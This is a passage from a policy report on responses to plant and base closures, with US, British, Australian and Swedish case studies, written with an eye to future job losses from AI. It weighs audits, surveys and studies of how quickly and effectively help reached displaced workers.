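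A local redevelopment authority could plan how to reuse the site and take over much of the land. Local governments could get property for schools, parks or airports at little or no cost, and there was a separate route for land that would be used to create jobs. The Defense Department had expected to earn about $4.7 billion from land sales but took in about $595 million, mainly because national policy shifted towards helping the towns.

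Federal agencies also spent about $1.9 billion on redevelopment aid, according to *Military Base Closures* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Divided among the major closures alone, that is almost $20 million each. Governments have sometimes set up a similar body, such as Australia's Latrobe Valley Authority, after an industrial closure, but they have rarely provided the whole package.

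Outcomes after military base closures look good. By October 2003, new jobs had replaced almost 72% of the civilian jobs the military had cut at its bases. Of the 62 communities near major closures that GAO followed, 69% had unemployment at or below the national average in 2004, and 48% had faster growth in income per head than the national average between 1999 and 2001.

None of these figures measures what the help achieved. If closures did no lasting harm, one would expect about half the towns to beat the national average on either measure, and many bases may have been in areas that were growing anyway. GAO did not compare the towns with similar ones that kept their bases. The 72% is also a count of jobs, which does not show whether former base workers got any of them.

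Hooker and Knetter (2001), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures*, provide a better test. They used county records of jobs and income around closures between 1971 and 1994 to estimate a multiplier, the total number of jobs a county loses for each one that leaves with the base. Most of their estimates were below one, meaning that a county typically lost fewer than 1,000 jobs in total when a base took 1,000 away. Income per head barely changed on average.

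Impact studies usually assume much larger knock-on losses than Hooker and Knetter found. The input-output estimate for Lexington, for example, is that Nebraska loses about 2.2 jobs for every job at the plant. Their result is a good reason to think such forecasts are too pessimistic, at least once a few years have passed.

It is weaker evidence that the help towns received worked, because many of the closures in the data came before the 1988 round. Local economies seem to have coped fairly well without the full package of help offered in the 1990s.

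A base also differs from a factory in ways that make recovery easier. When a base closes, the military transfers most of the soldiers elsewhere, so they do not look for work locally. Tyson's workers in Lexington mostly had homes there and no transfer to go to. Soldiers can also shop and see a doctor on the base, so local businesses depend on them less than on factory workers. And the town may inherit a runway, housing and offices, which are easier to reuse than a slaughterhouse.

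The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011), a review of existing studies, concluded that most towns avoided the disaster they had feared, but that rural towns could suffer more and take longer to recover.

### How long it took to reuse the land

Free land is worth little until someone can use it, and the Defense Department was slow to transfer land from closed military bases. By September 2004, sixteen years after the first of four rounds of closures and nine years after the last, it had transferred 72% of the 504,000 acres it no longer needed. The share had been 42% two years earlier, and two large transfers accounted for most of the increase.

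Pollution was the main reason for the delay. Old bases can contain fuel, solvents and unexploded shells, and the military had to make each site safe for its intended use before giving up ownership. It had spent $8.3 billion on cleanup by 2003 and expected to need another $3.6 billion, a total of about six times what federal agencies spent on redevelopment.

Leasing avoided part of the problem. A redevelopment authority could rent out a hangar while cleanup continued around it, and leases raised the share of land in use to 90%. A lease is less useful to an employer who wants to build, because a bank may be unwilling to lend against land the firm doesn't own.

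Later closures had the same trouble. Congress approved another round in 2005, and more than a decade later officials in Portsmouth, Rhode Island, were still waiting to receive polluted Navy land, according to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures*. They complained that the Navy had given them no clear date for finishing the cleanup.

A closed steelworks or chemical plant may leave land as contaminated as an air base's, and its owner may be bankrupt, whereas the Defense Department has to pay to clean up its bases. Laid-off workers cannot wait nine years for a new employer on the old site, so a redevelopment authority would help them more by starting with clean land elsewhere or with firms that already have room to expand.

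### The Build Back Better Regional Challenge and Recompete

The EDA recently tried to put some of this into practice through two federal programmes. In 2022 it awarded about $1 billion of pandemic-relief money through the Build Back Better Regional Challenge to 21 regional groups of local governments, colleges and employers. Each group proposed several linked projects to build up an industry in its area.

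The Recompete Pilot Program is closer to Bartik's ideas and drew partly on his research. It gives flexible grants to places where few people aged 25 to 54 have jobs, and those places can spend the money on many of the business and job-access services described above. In 2022 Derek Kilmer, then a congressman from Washington State, proposed spending an average of more than $17 billion a year on it for ten years. Congress authorised a one-time $1 billion and then provided $200 million.

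Bartik's round figure is about $100,000 for each extra resident in work. At that rate, $200 million would help about 2,000 people nationwide, enough to offset one large plant closure. More than 30 million people in the country live in severely distressed areas.

Bartik points out that the small budget also makes the programme nearly impossible to evaluate. If a $30 million award put 300 more people to work in an area with 60,000 jobs, employment would rise by 0.5%, and it could easily change by more than that in an ordinary year. An evaluator who compared winners with rejected applicants, as Busso and colleagues did, could therefore find no effect even if the money had worked as planned.

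In 2024 Bartik and two colleagues reported that jobs were growing in distressed counties as new federal policies took effect. It is hard to tell how much of that growth came from Recompete, because the policies arrived together and some were far bigger, including $53 billion for the semiconductor industry. Leibenluft calls the Challenge and Recompete promising models that would need to be much larger.

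Neither programme has the steady funding that Bartik recommends, and a town whose plant closes in late 2026 cannot count on either. Bartik estimates that helping every severely distressed area would cost around $20 billion a year for at least ten years. States could free up that much by cutting their tax incentives by less than a third. They would also have to send the money to their poorest places, and legislators from other areas have little reason to vote for that.

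Bartik proposes giving every area some aid and the neediest areas more, as the federal government and many states already do with school funding. The amount would depend on the local employment rate among people aged 25 to 54. This could suit job loss from AI because nobody would have to decide in advance which places would suffer, or prove that AI was the cause.

The employment figures that cover every county are five-year averages, and the latest that Bartik used run from 2019 to 2023. A closure in 2026 would count in full only in the average for 2026 to 2030, so a formula based on these figures would send a town like Lexington its full share several years after the workers needed it. Monthly unemployment figures come out sooner, but they leave out people who have given up looking for work.

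## Case studies of bodies that handled closures

Most of the evidence on bodies that handle closures comes from case studies, which draw on documents, interviews and follow-up surveys. This is because a body has to combine several kinds of help within weeks, usually only once and in one place, so its work is harder to test than a single grant or training course. The questions for each case are what the body could order others to do, how much money and warning it had, what it did with them, and how the workers fared. Few cases have a control group, so it also matters how a control group might have changed the findings.

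### MG Rover in Birmingham

The Longbridge car plant in Birmingham, England, had two task forces, one in 2000 while it was still running and one when it closed in 2005. In 2000 the German carmaker BMW broke up the Rover group, kept the Mini and sold Longbridge to a local consortium for £10. Stephen Byers, the trade and industry secretary, set up the first task force under Advantage West Midlands, the government agency for the region's economy. Bentley, Bailey and de Ruyter (2010), in *The MG Rover Closure and Policy Response*, list that task force's funding as £17 million to make suppliers more productive, £19.7 million to help them find customers outside Rover, and £22 million for redevelopment.

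Some accounts credit this early work with saving 10,000 to 12,000 jobs. Bailey and de Ruyter (2015), in *Plant closures, precariousness and policy responses*, more cautiously suggest that it could have saved thousands. Both estimates depend on how many suppliers would have failed without the help, which nobody could observe. Suppliers also had their own reasons to look for new customers after BMW left. The losses in 2005 are consistent with a real effect, because officials first feared 12,000 job losses and the later estimate was about 8,500, including 6,300 at the plant. But forecasts of knock-on losses are often too high, as they were for American military base closures.

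The company, by then called MG Rover, collapsed in April 2005. The government had been working discreetly on a plan since December 2004 and had paid consultants to estimate the damage. The workers had no such warning, and one recalled shop stewards insisting until the last minute that a deal with a Shanghai company would go through.

The task force set up that month could advise ministers and the regional agency but could not give orders. Its members came from the national government, councils, unions, employers and universities. Jobcentre Plus, the national job centre service, had no seat and worked through a separate operational group. Community organisations had no seat either, though the task force took their advice. The partners of Rover workers formed their own group and raised the problem of car loans. Workers were then able to extend and refinance their loans, so they could still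 drive to look for work.

The national government provided £156 million, and the regional agency and Birmingham City Council added £10 million each. About £50 million was for training, or nearly £8,000 for each job lost at the plant. Another £40 million was for statutory redundancy payments and related help. The state owes those payments to the staff of any insolvent firm in Britain, so the £176 million total overstates the extra help.

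Because planning had started early, help came quickly in the first weeks. Jobcentre Plus took on 160 extra staff, ran a double shift and registered at least 5,300 people for benefits in seven days. MG Rover's personnel department stayed open until December to help process redundancy payments. Officials relaxed a rule that would have stopped people's benefits if they studied for more than a few hours a week. Colleges put on extra courses over the summer, and firms that hired former Rover workers got free training for them and £50 a week towards their induction. Suppliers in difficulty could borrow between £50,000 and £500,000 if they had a workable recovery plan.

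### Three years after Longbridge closed

Researchers interviewed 204 former Rover workers by telephone in April 2008. About 90% had some kind of work. Nearly three-quarters of the sample had full-time jobs, 11% were self-employed and just under 5% worked part time.

Most of them earned less than before. Bailey and de Ruyter put the median loss at £5,640 a year, unadjusted for inflation, while the 2010 paper gives almost the same figure as a loss in real terms. The survey's medians support the 2010 paper. Median pay fell from £24,000 at Rover to £20,800 in 2008, which was worth £18,728 in 2005 prices, a real fall of 22%. A third of the workers earned more than they had at Rover, and managers in particular had gained.

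Median pay fell least for people who stayed in manufacturing, by £1,100, and most for those who moved into education, by £7,390. People who found work within six months of the closure earned more three years later than those who took longer. Returning to work quickly may have protected their pay, as the American wage insurance study suggested, or employers may have hired the strongest candidates first.

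The new jobs were less secure too. About 14% of those re-employed had temporary, casual or agency work, compared with 5.6% across the UK. Only a quarter of the sample still had the job they held in late 2005. Roughly four in five of the self-employed had a single client, so they depended on one firm without an employee's legal protection. When researchers interviewed some of the workers again during the financial crisis, several had already lost their new jobs.

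Workers gave the task force little credit. About 70% said they had found work through their own efforts or personal contacts, and only 6% felt the government had supported them adequately. Anger about the closure itself may explain some of this, but workers also had practical complaints about insensitive case workers and confusing advice on which courses were free. A few had retrained for work they turned out to dislike and could not get funding for a second course.

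Most of the money was for suppliers and laid-off workers, so it did less for the surrounding neighbourhoods. Birmingham City Council had to deal with much of the wider local harm. Its £10 million helped pay for community support such as debt advice, and the council had to use European funds for other local projects. Two more local bodies later took on the effects on the neighbourhoods and the longer-term future of Longbridge and nearby Northfield.

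Without a comparison group, the 90% doesn't show how much the task force helped. The regional economy was growing until 2008, and skilled workers with an average of 21 years at one firm might have found jobs in similar numbers without a task force. The 204 had also volunteered in response to a letter, and workers who were doing badly may have been less willing to talk for an hour about their finances. The ideal comparison would be workers of the same age and trade from a nearby plant that closed in the same years without special help. Following workers through tax records would have avoided relying on volunteers.

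The region kept some of what it had learned. In the 2009 recession, Advantage West Midlands reopened the supplier loan fund with £9 million, and a new task force dealt with the closure of LDV, a Birmingham van maker. The next national government abolished the regional agencies. In 2015, Bailey and de Ruyter were unsure who would coordinate such a response in future.

### The Latrobe Valley after Hazelwood

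The government of Victoria, Australia, tried something more ambitious when the Hazelwood coal-fired power station closed in the Latrobe Valley, less than two hours from Melbourne. On 3 November 2016, the French company Engie announced that it would close the station and its mine at the end of March, five months later. A week before the announcement, the federal energy minister had said that, as far as he knew, Engie had not decided to close it. The station had 300 contractors and 450 permanent staff, who were 52 years old on average and had worked there for an average of 25 years.

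People in the valley had reason to doubt official promises. More than 8,000 power workers had lost their jobs after the state began to privatise the industry in 1994, and later plans to revive the area had mostly failed, according to *After the Hazelwood coal fired power station closure* (Wiseman, Workman and colleagues, 2020).

Within two days of the announcement, the state government promised about A$266 million and a new body, the Latrobe Valley Authority. The federal government added A$43 million. The authority was a branch of a state department with its own name and budget and mostly local staff. It could fund services, firms and community projects, but it could not force Engie to delay the closure or other employers to hire.

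The authority's main programme for workers was the Worker Transition Service, which offered career advice, training, financial counselling and help for families. The regional trades and labour council ran part of it and insisted on a support officer from the power industry. Workers could come in without an appointment. Much of the training was short. Many workers had learned their trade on site and lacked nationally recognised certificates, so they took courses such as working at heights (291 people), working in confined spaces (235) and rail track safety (223).

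The most unusual measure was a transfer scheme with the valley's other coal-fired power stations. Older workers there could retire early with help from state money, and Hazelwood workers took the jobs they left. The government aimed for 150 transfers. It achieved about 90, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the closure of the Hazelwood and Yallourn power stations* (2022), or 96 by Wiseman and colleagues' count.

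The shortfall was not due to a lack of interest in early retirement. The mining union told the inquiry that 230 workers at the other stations had formally expressed interest, and that the companies had not let all of them leave. It also believed that only half of the later vacancies went to Hazelwood workers. The managers who hired them were pleased. One at AGL, which owned a neighbouring station, said the company could train them faster because they already had the skills.

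The scheme's budget was A$20 million, including A$6 million for a separate hiring subsidy. If the remaining A$14 million was all for transfers, each of the 90 transfers cost about A$156,000. That is expensive for one job, but each transfer gave one worker a skilled job at similar pay and let another retire early. The scheme worked only because similar plants nearby were staying open, and the inquiry expected such schemes to help less as the remaining coal stations closed.

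### Were 74% in work or 26% out of work?

Two figures for Hazelwood workers nearly three years after the closure seem to conflict. The Latrobe Valley Authority reported in 2019 that 74% of the former workforce were "in employment or not looking for work". Oxford Economics Australia's *Regional Economic Transition Analysis* (2025) reports that 26% were unemployed and treats this as a poor result.

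Both figures come from the same count, in which 74% were either working or outside the job market and the remaining 26% were looking for work. The authority's 74% is less informative because it groups a 60-year-old who gave up looking with a fitter who has a new full-time job. Two other counts help to separate people who found work from those who stopped looking.

| Count | In work | Looking for work | Neither |
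|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019, 850 users of the transition service | 76% | 22% | 2% (no status given) |
| Late 2019, former Hazelwood workforce | 74% in work or not looking, together | 26% | included in the 74% |
| March 2021, former Hazelwood workers who used the service | 79% | 16% | 5% retired |

Of the 850 service users counted in 2019, 306 (36%) had full-time jobs, 35 had part-time jobs and 307 were casual workers, who in Australia usually have no paid leave or guaranteed hours. The 850 included people from other closed firms and some family members, so the group does not match the Hazelwood workforce exactly.

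By March 2021, 5% of the Hazelwood workers had retired, and about 17% of those still in the job market were looking for work. The rate for the whole local area had been 4% in late 2019, before the pandemic. Most of the Hazelwood workers had jobs, but as a group they did much worse than their neighbours, even after four years of personal help. This doesn't mean the help failed, because they were older and had lost unusually well-paid jobs.

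The regional figures look far better. Average unemployment in Latrobe-Gippsland, the wider statistical area, fell from 7.8% in the year before the closure to 6.4% in the year after, and then to about 4%, slightly below the rest of Victoria outside Melbourne. Wiseman and colleagues call this promising evidence for the package. They also cite a study of Australian coal plant closures from 2012 to 2017, which found that local unemployment typically rose by about 0.7 percentage points in the following months. By comparison, the region's 1.4-point fall seems impressive.

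The evidence that the authority caused the improvement is still weak. Latrobe-Gippsland had about 133,000 people in work, so the 750 Hazelwood jobs were less than 0.6% of the total, and ordinary growth could easily hide their loss. The whole state was also growing, and the consultancy KPMG found that the valley grew more slowly than the rest of the state between 2016 and 2019. In Latrobe City, the council area with the power stations, output barely changed between 2016 and 2020. A proper test would compare the area with other coal districts that lost a station and received less aid, and would follow people who moved away.

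### Where the A$266 million went

The share of the money meant for workers depends on which spending is counted. The state's list for November 2016 totals A$265.5 million, including A$22 million for the transition service and A$20 million for the transfer scheme and hiring subsidy. Oxford Economics Australia says 90% went to economic diversification, but that is based on a longer list that includes A$345 million for the railway to Melbourne.

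| What the total includes | Total (A$ million) | For workers (A$ million) | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package of November 2016 | 265.5 | 42 | 16% |
| Longer list without the railway | 346.3 | 42 | 12% |
| Longer list with the railway | 691.3 | 42 | 6% |

Even the smallest share, A$42 million, is large per person, at A$56,000 for each of the 750 jobs. Calling the rest "diversification" is generous, because the largest item in the original package was A$65 million for sports and community facilities, which the government later raised to A$85 million. New pools and stadiums can make a town more pleasant and provide building work, but they do little to attract employers. Some residents told ABC News in 2017 that the valley needed jobs rather than new pools.

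The government announced many projects before anyone could know whether they would happen. In October 2018 it promised to support a factory for electric vans with up to 500 jobs. A year later the authority was still looking for a site. One submission to the 2022 inquiry said the region had seen no significant large-scale investment to offset the jobs lost at Hazelwood.

Members of the Parliament of Victoria committee that ran the inquiry disagreed about how the authority should account for its spending. The majority found that the authority was working effectively, but recommended that the government publish the industry, hours and duration of the jobs it had helped to create, and that the authority list its performance indicators on its website. It is hard to see how the committee could judge the authority's effect on jobs without that information.

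The opposition went further in its minority report, calling for the authority to publish quarterly results against its targets and to spend none of the A$7.5 million in that year's budget on promoting itself. The majority wanted more publicity because its survey had found that people who had dealt with the authority thought better of it than those who had not. This might mean that the help was good, but people who had received money or services also had a reason to rate the authority more favourably.

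The state abolished the authority in February 2025 and passed its work to Regional Development Victoria. Yallourn, the next power station in the valley to close, is due to shut in 2028. Its owner gave seven years' notice and has promised A$10 million for career planning and training. Yallourn's workers will have far more time to prepare than Hazelwood's did, but they won't have help from the authority, which had learned how to run a transfer scheme.

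### Sweden's job security councils

Employers and unions jointly run Sweden's job security councils, which are permanent, unlike the Rover task force and the Latrobe Valley Authority, which were set up in response to emergencies. The best known, TRR, dates from 1974 and serves salaried staff in private firms. TSL has served blue-collar workers in the private sector since 2004. Employers typically pay a levy of around 0.3% of their wage bill each year, whether or not they lay anyone off.

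The arrangement is a form of insurance for firms as well as workers, and most of the steps are routine by the time a layoff comes:

1. The employer negotiates with the union over the cuts, as Swedish law requires.
2. Workers who have been with the firm long enough, usually a year, qualify for the council's help.
3. An adviser contacts them during the notice period, while they are still drawing full pay. By law this lasts from one to six months, depending on length of service.
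4. The adviser helps with job search, short courses or starting a business, and can continue after the job has ended.

A council cannot stop a layoff. Workers without a collective agreement had no such help until a 2022 reform set up a public body to give them a basic version of it. The reform also created state grants for mid-career study.

The councils report that most of their clients, often 80% to 90%, move on to a new job, study or self-employment. The OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) reported that over 85% of displaced workers across Sweden were back in work within a year, an excellent rate by international standards. But that figure includes workers the councils did not help, so it cannot show how much the councils contributed. Sweden also has a strong public employment service and employers who expect people to change jobs after a layoff, which may help explain the rate.

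At least one study of TSL, Josefine Andersson's *Early counselling of displaced workers* (2017), has a control group. Blue-collar workers needed a year's service to qualify for TSL's help, so Andersson compared people who had worked just under a year before a mass layoff with people who had worked just over a year. The two groups are much alike, but only the second was eligible. Andersson found no sign that eligibility made people less likely to become unemployed, shortened their unemployment or raised their income. Eligibility did seem to make their next job last longer.

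This result is disappointing for a much-admired model, but it applies to the workers who probably needed help least. Someone with a year at a firm has recently looked for work and has few skills that are useful only there. The average Rover worker had been in the same place for 21 years. Andersson's study doesn't show whether early counselling does more for long-serving workers, and the eligibility rule can't be used to find out, because all of them qualify.

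### Longer notice

Part of the councils' success may come from the notice period. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Jonas Cederlöf, Peter Fredriksson, Arash Nekoei and David Seim, 2025) studies the effect of notice separately. Many Swedish white-collar agreements give long-serving staff more notice if they are at least 55 when they lose their jobs. The paper compares people laid off just before and just after their 55th birthday, much as the American wage insurance study compared workers on either side of 50.

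Workers entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and had higher pay in their new jobs, most likely because they could search while still employed. People who know they are leaving may work less hard, so some firms paid workers extra to leave sooner. A rule about notice can therefore partly turn into a rule about severance pay.

This is the firmest evidence in any of these cases that a specific design feature helps, and the feature costs the public little. However, the evidence comes from experienced white-collar workers, mostly laid off in ordinary times. In a one-employer town, five months' notice may not help much if hundreds of people are searching for the same few vacancies. Longer notice also gives officials time to recruit advisers and book courses, a benefit the study did not measure. In Birmingham, officials had that time because the government had prepared in secret,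 but the workers were given no extra time.

### The Armour automation fund

American meatpackers had tried a joint fund decades earlier. Armour closed several old plants in 1959 as it moved to newer, more mechanised ones. Its contract with two unions that year created an Automation Fund of up to $500,000, which the company financed through a small charge on each ton of meat it shipped. A committee of managers and union officials with a neutral chair decided how to spend the money. The committee could study the problem and try out remedies, but it could not stop a closure.

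The committee's first attempt, after the Oklahoma City plant closed in 1960, went badly. More than 400 people had lost their jobs, and the committee offered them aptitude tests and paid for courses. About 170 took the tests, and the testers judged only about 60 of them suitable for training. The rest learned, in effect, that their best hope was casual labour. Few of those who took courses found work that used their training. George Shultz and Arnold Weber, two economists who worked with the committee, describe the attempt in *Strategies for the Displaced Worker* (1966).

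At Fort Worth and later closures, the committee changed its methods. It put its own staff in the town, worked with the public employment office, and looked for employers instead of waiting for workers to finish courses. It relied less on test scores to decide who could learn. The unions also negotiated better rights to transfer to Armour's newer plants, with weekly pay for workers waiting for a place.

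Better placement at later closures doesn't prove that the new methods worked, because there was no comparison group and the American job market was much stronger by the mid-1960s than in 1960. But the committee did stay in place long enough to see its first plan fail and to try another. The fund depended on a union contract, which Tyson's workers in Lexington did not have.

### From a good design to a measured effect

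A case study is most useful when it identifies an obstacle and what removed it. Rover workers stood to lose their cars, and refinanced loans let them keep them. Hazelwood workers had skills but no certificates, and short courses supplied some of the certificates they lacked. Early retirement among older workers at the other power stations opened about 90 vacancies. Even without a control group, it is clear that these steps did what their designers intended, and another town could copy them. Nobody in Janesville found a similar way to open up jobs.

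It is much harder to estimate how many more people ended up in work because of the task force. If 80% of Rover's workers would have found jobs within three years without it, the help put an extra 630 of the 6,300 into work, and the £50 million for training comes to about £79,000 for each of them. If 88% would have found jobs anyway, the gain is 126 people at almost £400,000 each. The 2008 interviews are equally consistent with both assumptions.

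A small comparison group would not have settled the question either. A survey of 204 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points around a figure of 90%. With a second group of the same size, researchers would probably have missed any difference smaller than about eight points, and most of the effects in the trials of job centres and training were no larger than that.

Tax and employment records for everyone at the plant, and for thousands of similar workers elsewhere, would show much more clearly whether the help worked. They are most useful when a rule decides who gets help, as in Sweden, where Andersson could compare people on either side of a fixed cutoff. A task force that treats everyone at one plant alike creates no such cutoff. Officials could instead use a lottery to choose which half of the staff start with an adviser a few months before the rest. A lottery is also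 fair when there are too few advisers to see everyone at once.

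## How many people were reached, how fast and with what money

A local adjustment body can help everyone it reaches and still make little difference to a town if it reaches few of the people who lost jobs, or reaches them a year late. Participation counts, budgets and audits are better evidence of how many people were reached and how soon than studies of results are. Much of the detail comes from GAO, Congress's auditor, which reviewed trade aid repeatedly between 2000 and 2012.

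### Counting the people who got help

The China shock eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs, according to an estimate Leibenluft quotes. TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The 2 million is a total for several years, so the share TAA reached depends on how long the losses took. If they were spread evenly over ten years, 200,000 jobs were lost each year, and TAA could have covered 65% of those workers and trained 25%. Over five years, the shares would be about 33% and 13%. These are upper limits, because many people in TAA had lost jobs to imports from other countries, and certification also covers workers who are only threatened with layoff.

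The number of workers approved for the programme could rise quickly, reaching nearly 700,000 in 1980 and about 280,000 in fiscal 2010, the highest figure since 1980. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012) counted just over 107,000 participants under the 2009 rules by the end of September 2011, about half of whom had enrolled in training. The fiscal 2010 approvals and the participant count cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that fewer than half of the approved workers took up the help.

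Take-up was higher in some places. In the five trade-related layoffs that GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2006) examined, most workers received some kind of federal re-employment service. That count includes services open to any unemployed person, so it is weak evidence of how many workers TAA itself reached.

Local job centres also train few people. Hyman and colleagues assembled records of 1.9 million training spells that federal workforce money (WIOA) paid for from 2012 to 2024. That is about 146,000 a year, or one for every 1,100 of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. The number of displaced workers trained each year was lower, because some people trained more than once and many trainees were low earners who had not lost a steady job.

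### From layoff to first service

Before starting a TAA course, workers had to wait for the Labor Department to rule on their petition, for the state to contact them and for an official to approve their training plan. GAO's published averages cover only the wait for the Labor Department's ruling.

| Petitions | Legal limit | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | 60 days for most petitions | 107 days |
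| Fiscal 2003 | 40 days | 38 days |
| Mid-2000s, three-year average | 40 days | 32 days |
| First quarter after the 2009 expansion took effect | 40 days | 153 days |

The department decided petitions faster after Congress shortened the time limit in 2002, according to GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2004), and it stayed fast for several years. Then Congress opened the programme to service workers during a recession. Petitions rose sharply, investigators had to apply 17 grounds for approval instead of seven, and for a while decisions were slowest when the most people needed help. A worker whose group petitioned on the day of the layoff would have used 22 of the usual 26 weeks of unemployment insurance before hearing the result. The department hired more staff, and waiting times fell substantially.

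Congress also tried to get workers into training faster. From 2002 they had to enrol within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of their layoff, whichever came later, unless they had a waiver. Officials in 41 states told GAO that people were starting sooner, but said that large layoffs left too little time to assess everyone's skills, so some workers probably chose unsuitable courses. Others missed the deadline and lost their extended income support. The 2009 law extended the deadline to 26 weeks.

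Between fiscal 2001 and 2003, 19 states stopped enrolling TAA workers in training at some point because they had run out of money for it, even though the national training budget doubled between 2002 and 2003. The federal government distributed the money quarterly based on each state's past spending, so a state with a sudden run of closures had a budget based on earlier months with fewer closures.

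The European Union has a similar problem with its Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps governments pay for retraining and job search after mass redundancies. A case originally needed 1,000 redundancies, but the EU lowered the threshold to 500 in 2009 and 200 in 2021, which opened the fund to smaller places. A government normally counts redundancies over four months and then has 12 weeks to apply. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then both approve the money. Governments can start helping people earlier and claim back part of the cost, so the fund does more to share the cost than to speed up the help.

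### Aid for whole towns came later still

In December 1993 Congress created the Community Adjustment and Investment Program for counties that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico. The programme opened 45 months later, in September 1997. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2000) traced much of the delay to the programme's governing committee of senior officials from six federal agencies, which spent most of the first three years settling the rules. The committee also approved its first round of grants late, on 1 August 2000 instead of by the end of March as planned.

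The programme had a budget of $42.5 million, but by guaranteeing bank loans to businesses it had supported about $257 million of financing by June 2000. Guarantees made up 99% of this financing, which reached 83 of the 228 eligible counties. They added less lending than the total suggests, because most of the bankers and business owners whom GAO interviewed said the loans would have gone ahead anyway. The programme's records showed 9,208 jobs created or kept, but these were forecasts from the businesses' applications, and nobody had checked them.

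The next attempt moved faster. Congress set up a new grant programme for trade-hit communities in February 2009, and the first money went out in late 2010, after the EDA had written new regulations, listed more than 450 eligible counties and invited bids. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012), a separate audit of these grants, found that the EDA had awarded $36.8 million to 36 of the more than 130 communities that applied. Only seven of the projects were finished by September 2012, and Congress had already repealed the programme.

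The EDA expected the grants to create 6,586 jobs, or about $5,600 of federal money per job. Bartik estimates that the cheapest kind of business services costs about $39,000 for each job it actually causes. The EDA based its figure on applicants' forecasts, which probably included many jobs that would have come anyway or that depended on other money.

The permanent programmes are bigger, but they have to cover the whole country. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the EDA about $468 million and the states about $1.1 billion in WIOA grants for displaced workers. The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposed closing the EDA and merging most job-training programmes into one smaller grant to the states. A local board that wants to hire advisers on permanent contracts has to allow for such proposals, even when Congress does not adopt them.

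### Six towns that imports hit hard

GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2001) totaled the assistance that reached six places in the late 1990s: El Paso, Texas; Martinsville, Virginia; Watsonville, California; Owosso, Michigan; Coushatta, Louisiana; and the area around Washington, North Carolina. GAO picked them because they were especially hard hit, so they show how the system worked under strain rather than in a typical case.

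The Labor Department certified 25,907 workers there between fiscal 1995 and 2000. They received about $85 million, an average of $3,300 each. Of that total, $66 million was income support and $19 million paid for training. GAO counted about $60 million in aid to the local economies, but $42.3 million of this was guaranteed loans to businesses, and a guarantee costs the government much less than its face value. Grants came to about $16 million, or roughly $620 for each certified worker. Washington, North Carolina, received none of the $60 million, although nearly 4,400 workers in the area had been certified.

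Officials in Owosso, Coushatta and Washington told GAO that they lacked the staff and expertise to win federal grants. Other towns struggled to find the local share of the cost that most grants required. When the appliance maker Sunbeam left Coushatta, a town of 2,299 people, in 1996, the town lost 500 jobs. It still managed to spend $1 million renovating the factory, which it owned. A pillow and mattress company moved in and employed about 200 people, many of them former Sunbeam workers. Few of the grants or loans in the audit can be linked so directly to new jobs for laid-off workers.

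El Paso, by contrast, got plenty of money but could not use it well. About 17,000 workers were certified between 1994 and early 2001, most of them from clothing and textile factories. Case managers had an average of 475 cases each in fiscal 1998 and 325 the year after. Workers told GAO that they got inconsistent information and no careers advice. At the peak, the city's training providers did not have enough seats, and the community college was not ready to teach the many people who needed bilingual classes in Spanish and English.

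In June 1998 the Labor Department gave El Paso another $45 million to help 4,500 of these workers, or $10,000 each. The money paid people to stay in class, but there were still too few suitable classes. A college official described the result as "warehousing dislocated workers". The grant's managers eventually offered workers cash to leave training and take whatever low-skilled jobs were available.

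GAO had no comparison group and the records of jobs and pay were incomplete, so nobody can tell from this evidence how many of the 4,500 would have done better with a smaller grant. But there was clearly a shortage of seats and teachers, and a large grant could not remove it in a few months.

### The town's own budget shrinks

The clothing maker Tultex, one of Martinsville's largest employers, went bankrupt without warning in December 1999. More than 2,000 people lost their jobs, and unemployment rose from about 9% to almost 20%. The company left more than $1 million in property tax unpaid. The city also lost the $1.4 million a year that Tultex had been paying for water and sewerage, and had to raise everyone else's rates to make up for it.

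Wherever a big employer leaves, house prices and shop sales fall to some degree, and local tax receipts then fall while more residents need help. American local governments are exposed to this because they raise about 61% of their revenue themselves, and property tax makes up about 80% of their tax receipts.

*Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) measured the effect across 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. It used Autor, Dorn and Hanson's measure of exposure, the rise in Chinese imports per local worker. A difference of $1,000 per worker is roughly the gap between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure in 2000–2007.

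| For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker | Change over ten years, relative to less exposed zones |
|---|---|
| Typical home value | −5.4% |
| Revenue that local governments raise themselves | −2.9% |
| Money from state and federal governments | No measurable change |
| Total local spending per head | About −1%, or $44 a year |
| Public welfare | −7.7% |
| Public housing | −6.8% |
| Public transport | −2.4% |
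| Schools | −0.9% |
| Police and fire services | No measurable change |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

(Spending is per head of population throughout.)

These are comparisons between places. Local budgets grew in most of the country, but more slowly in the exposed zones. The largest percentage cuts were to the services poorer residents use most, in places where poverty was rising. Police budgets held steady, but property crime rose.

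State and federal transfers did not fall on average, but they did not rise to fill the gap. Most of the money comes from the states, which distribute it by formulas based largely on population and poverty in census years. Feler and Senses also found that transfers to a zone fell when the rest of the state was exposed to imports too. A state can support one town if tax revenue from its other towns holds steady. If AI cut jobs in most of a state's towns at once, the state's own revenue would fall too, and this support could disappear.

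*Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* found that in the 1980s, spending per head had if anything risen faster in the places that imports later hit, so earlier trends are unlikely to explain the cuts. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) reran the analysis in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”* and found that the results generally held up when they built the sample in other ways. They also found that much of the saving came from spending less on fixed assets, such as buildings and roads, and that exposed governments ran down their cash and investments. This would have left those governments with less to offer a new employer and less in reserve for the next closure.

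### A worked example: 3,000 jobs in a year

Suppose a commuting zone with 100,000 workers loses 3% of its jobs in one year. Some of the assumptions below come from the record and others are guesses.

1. All 3,000 displaced workers live in the zone, and none has another job lined up.
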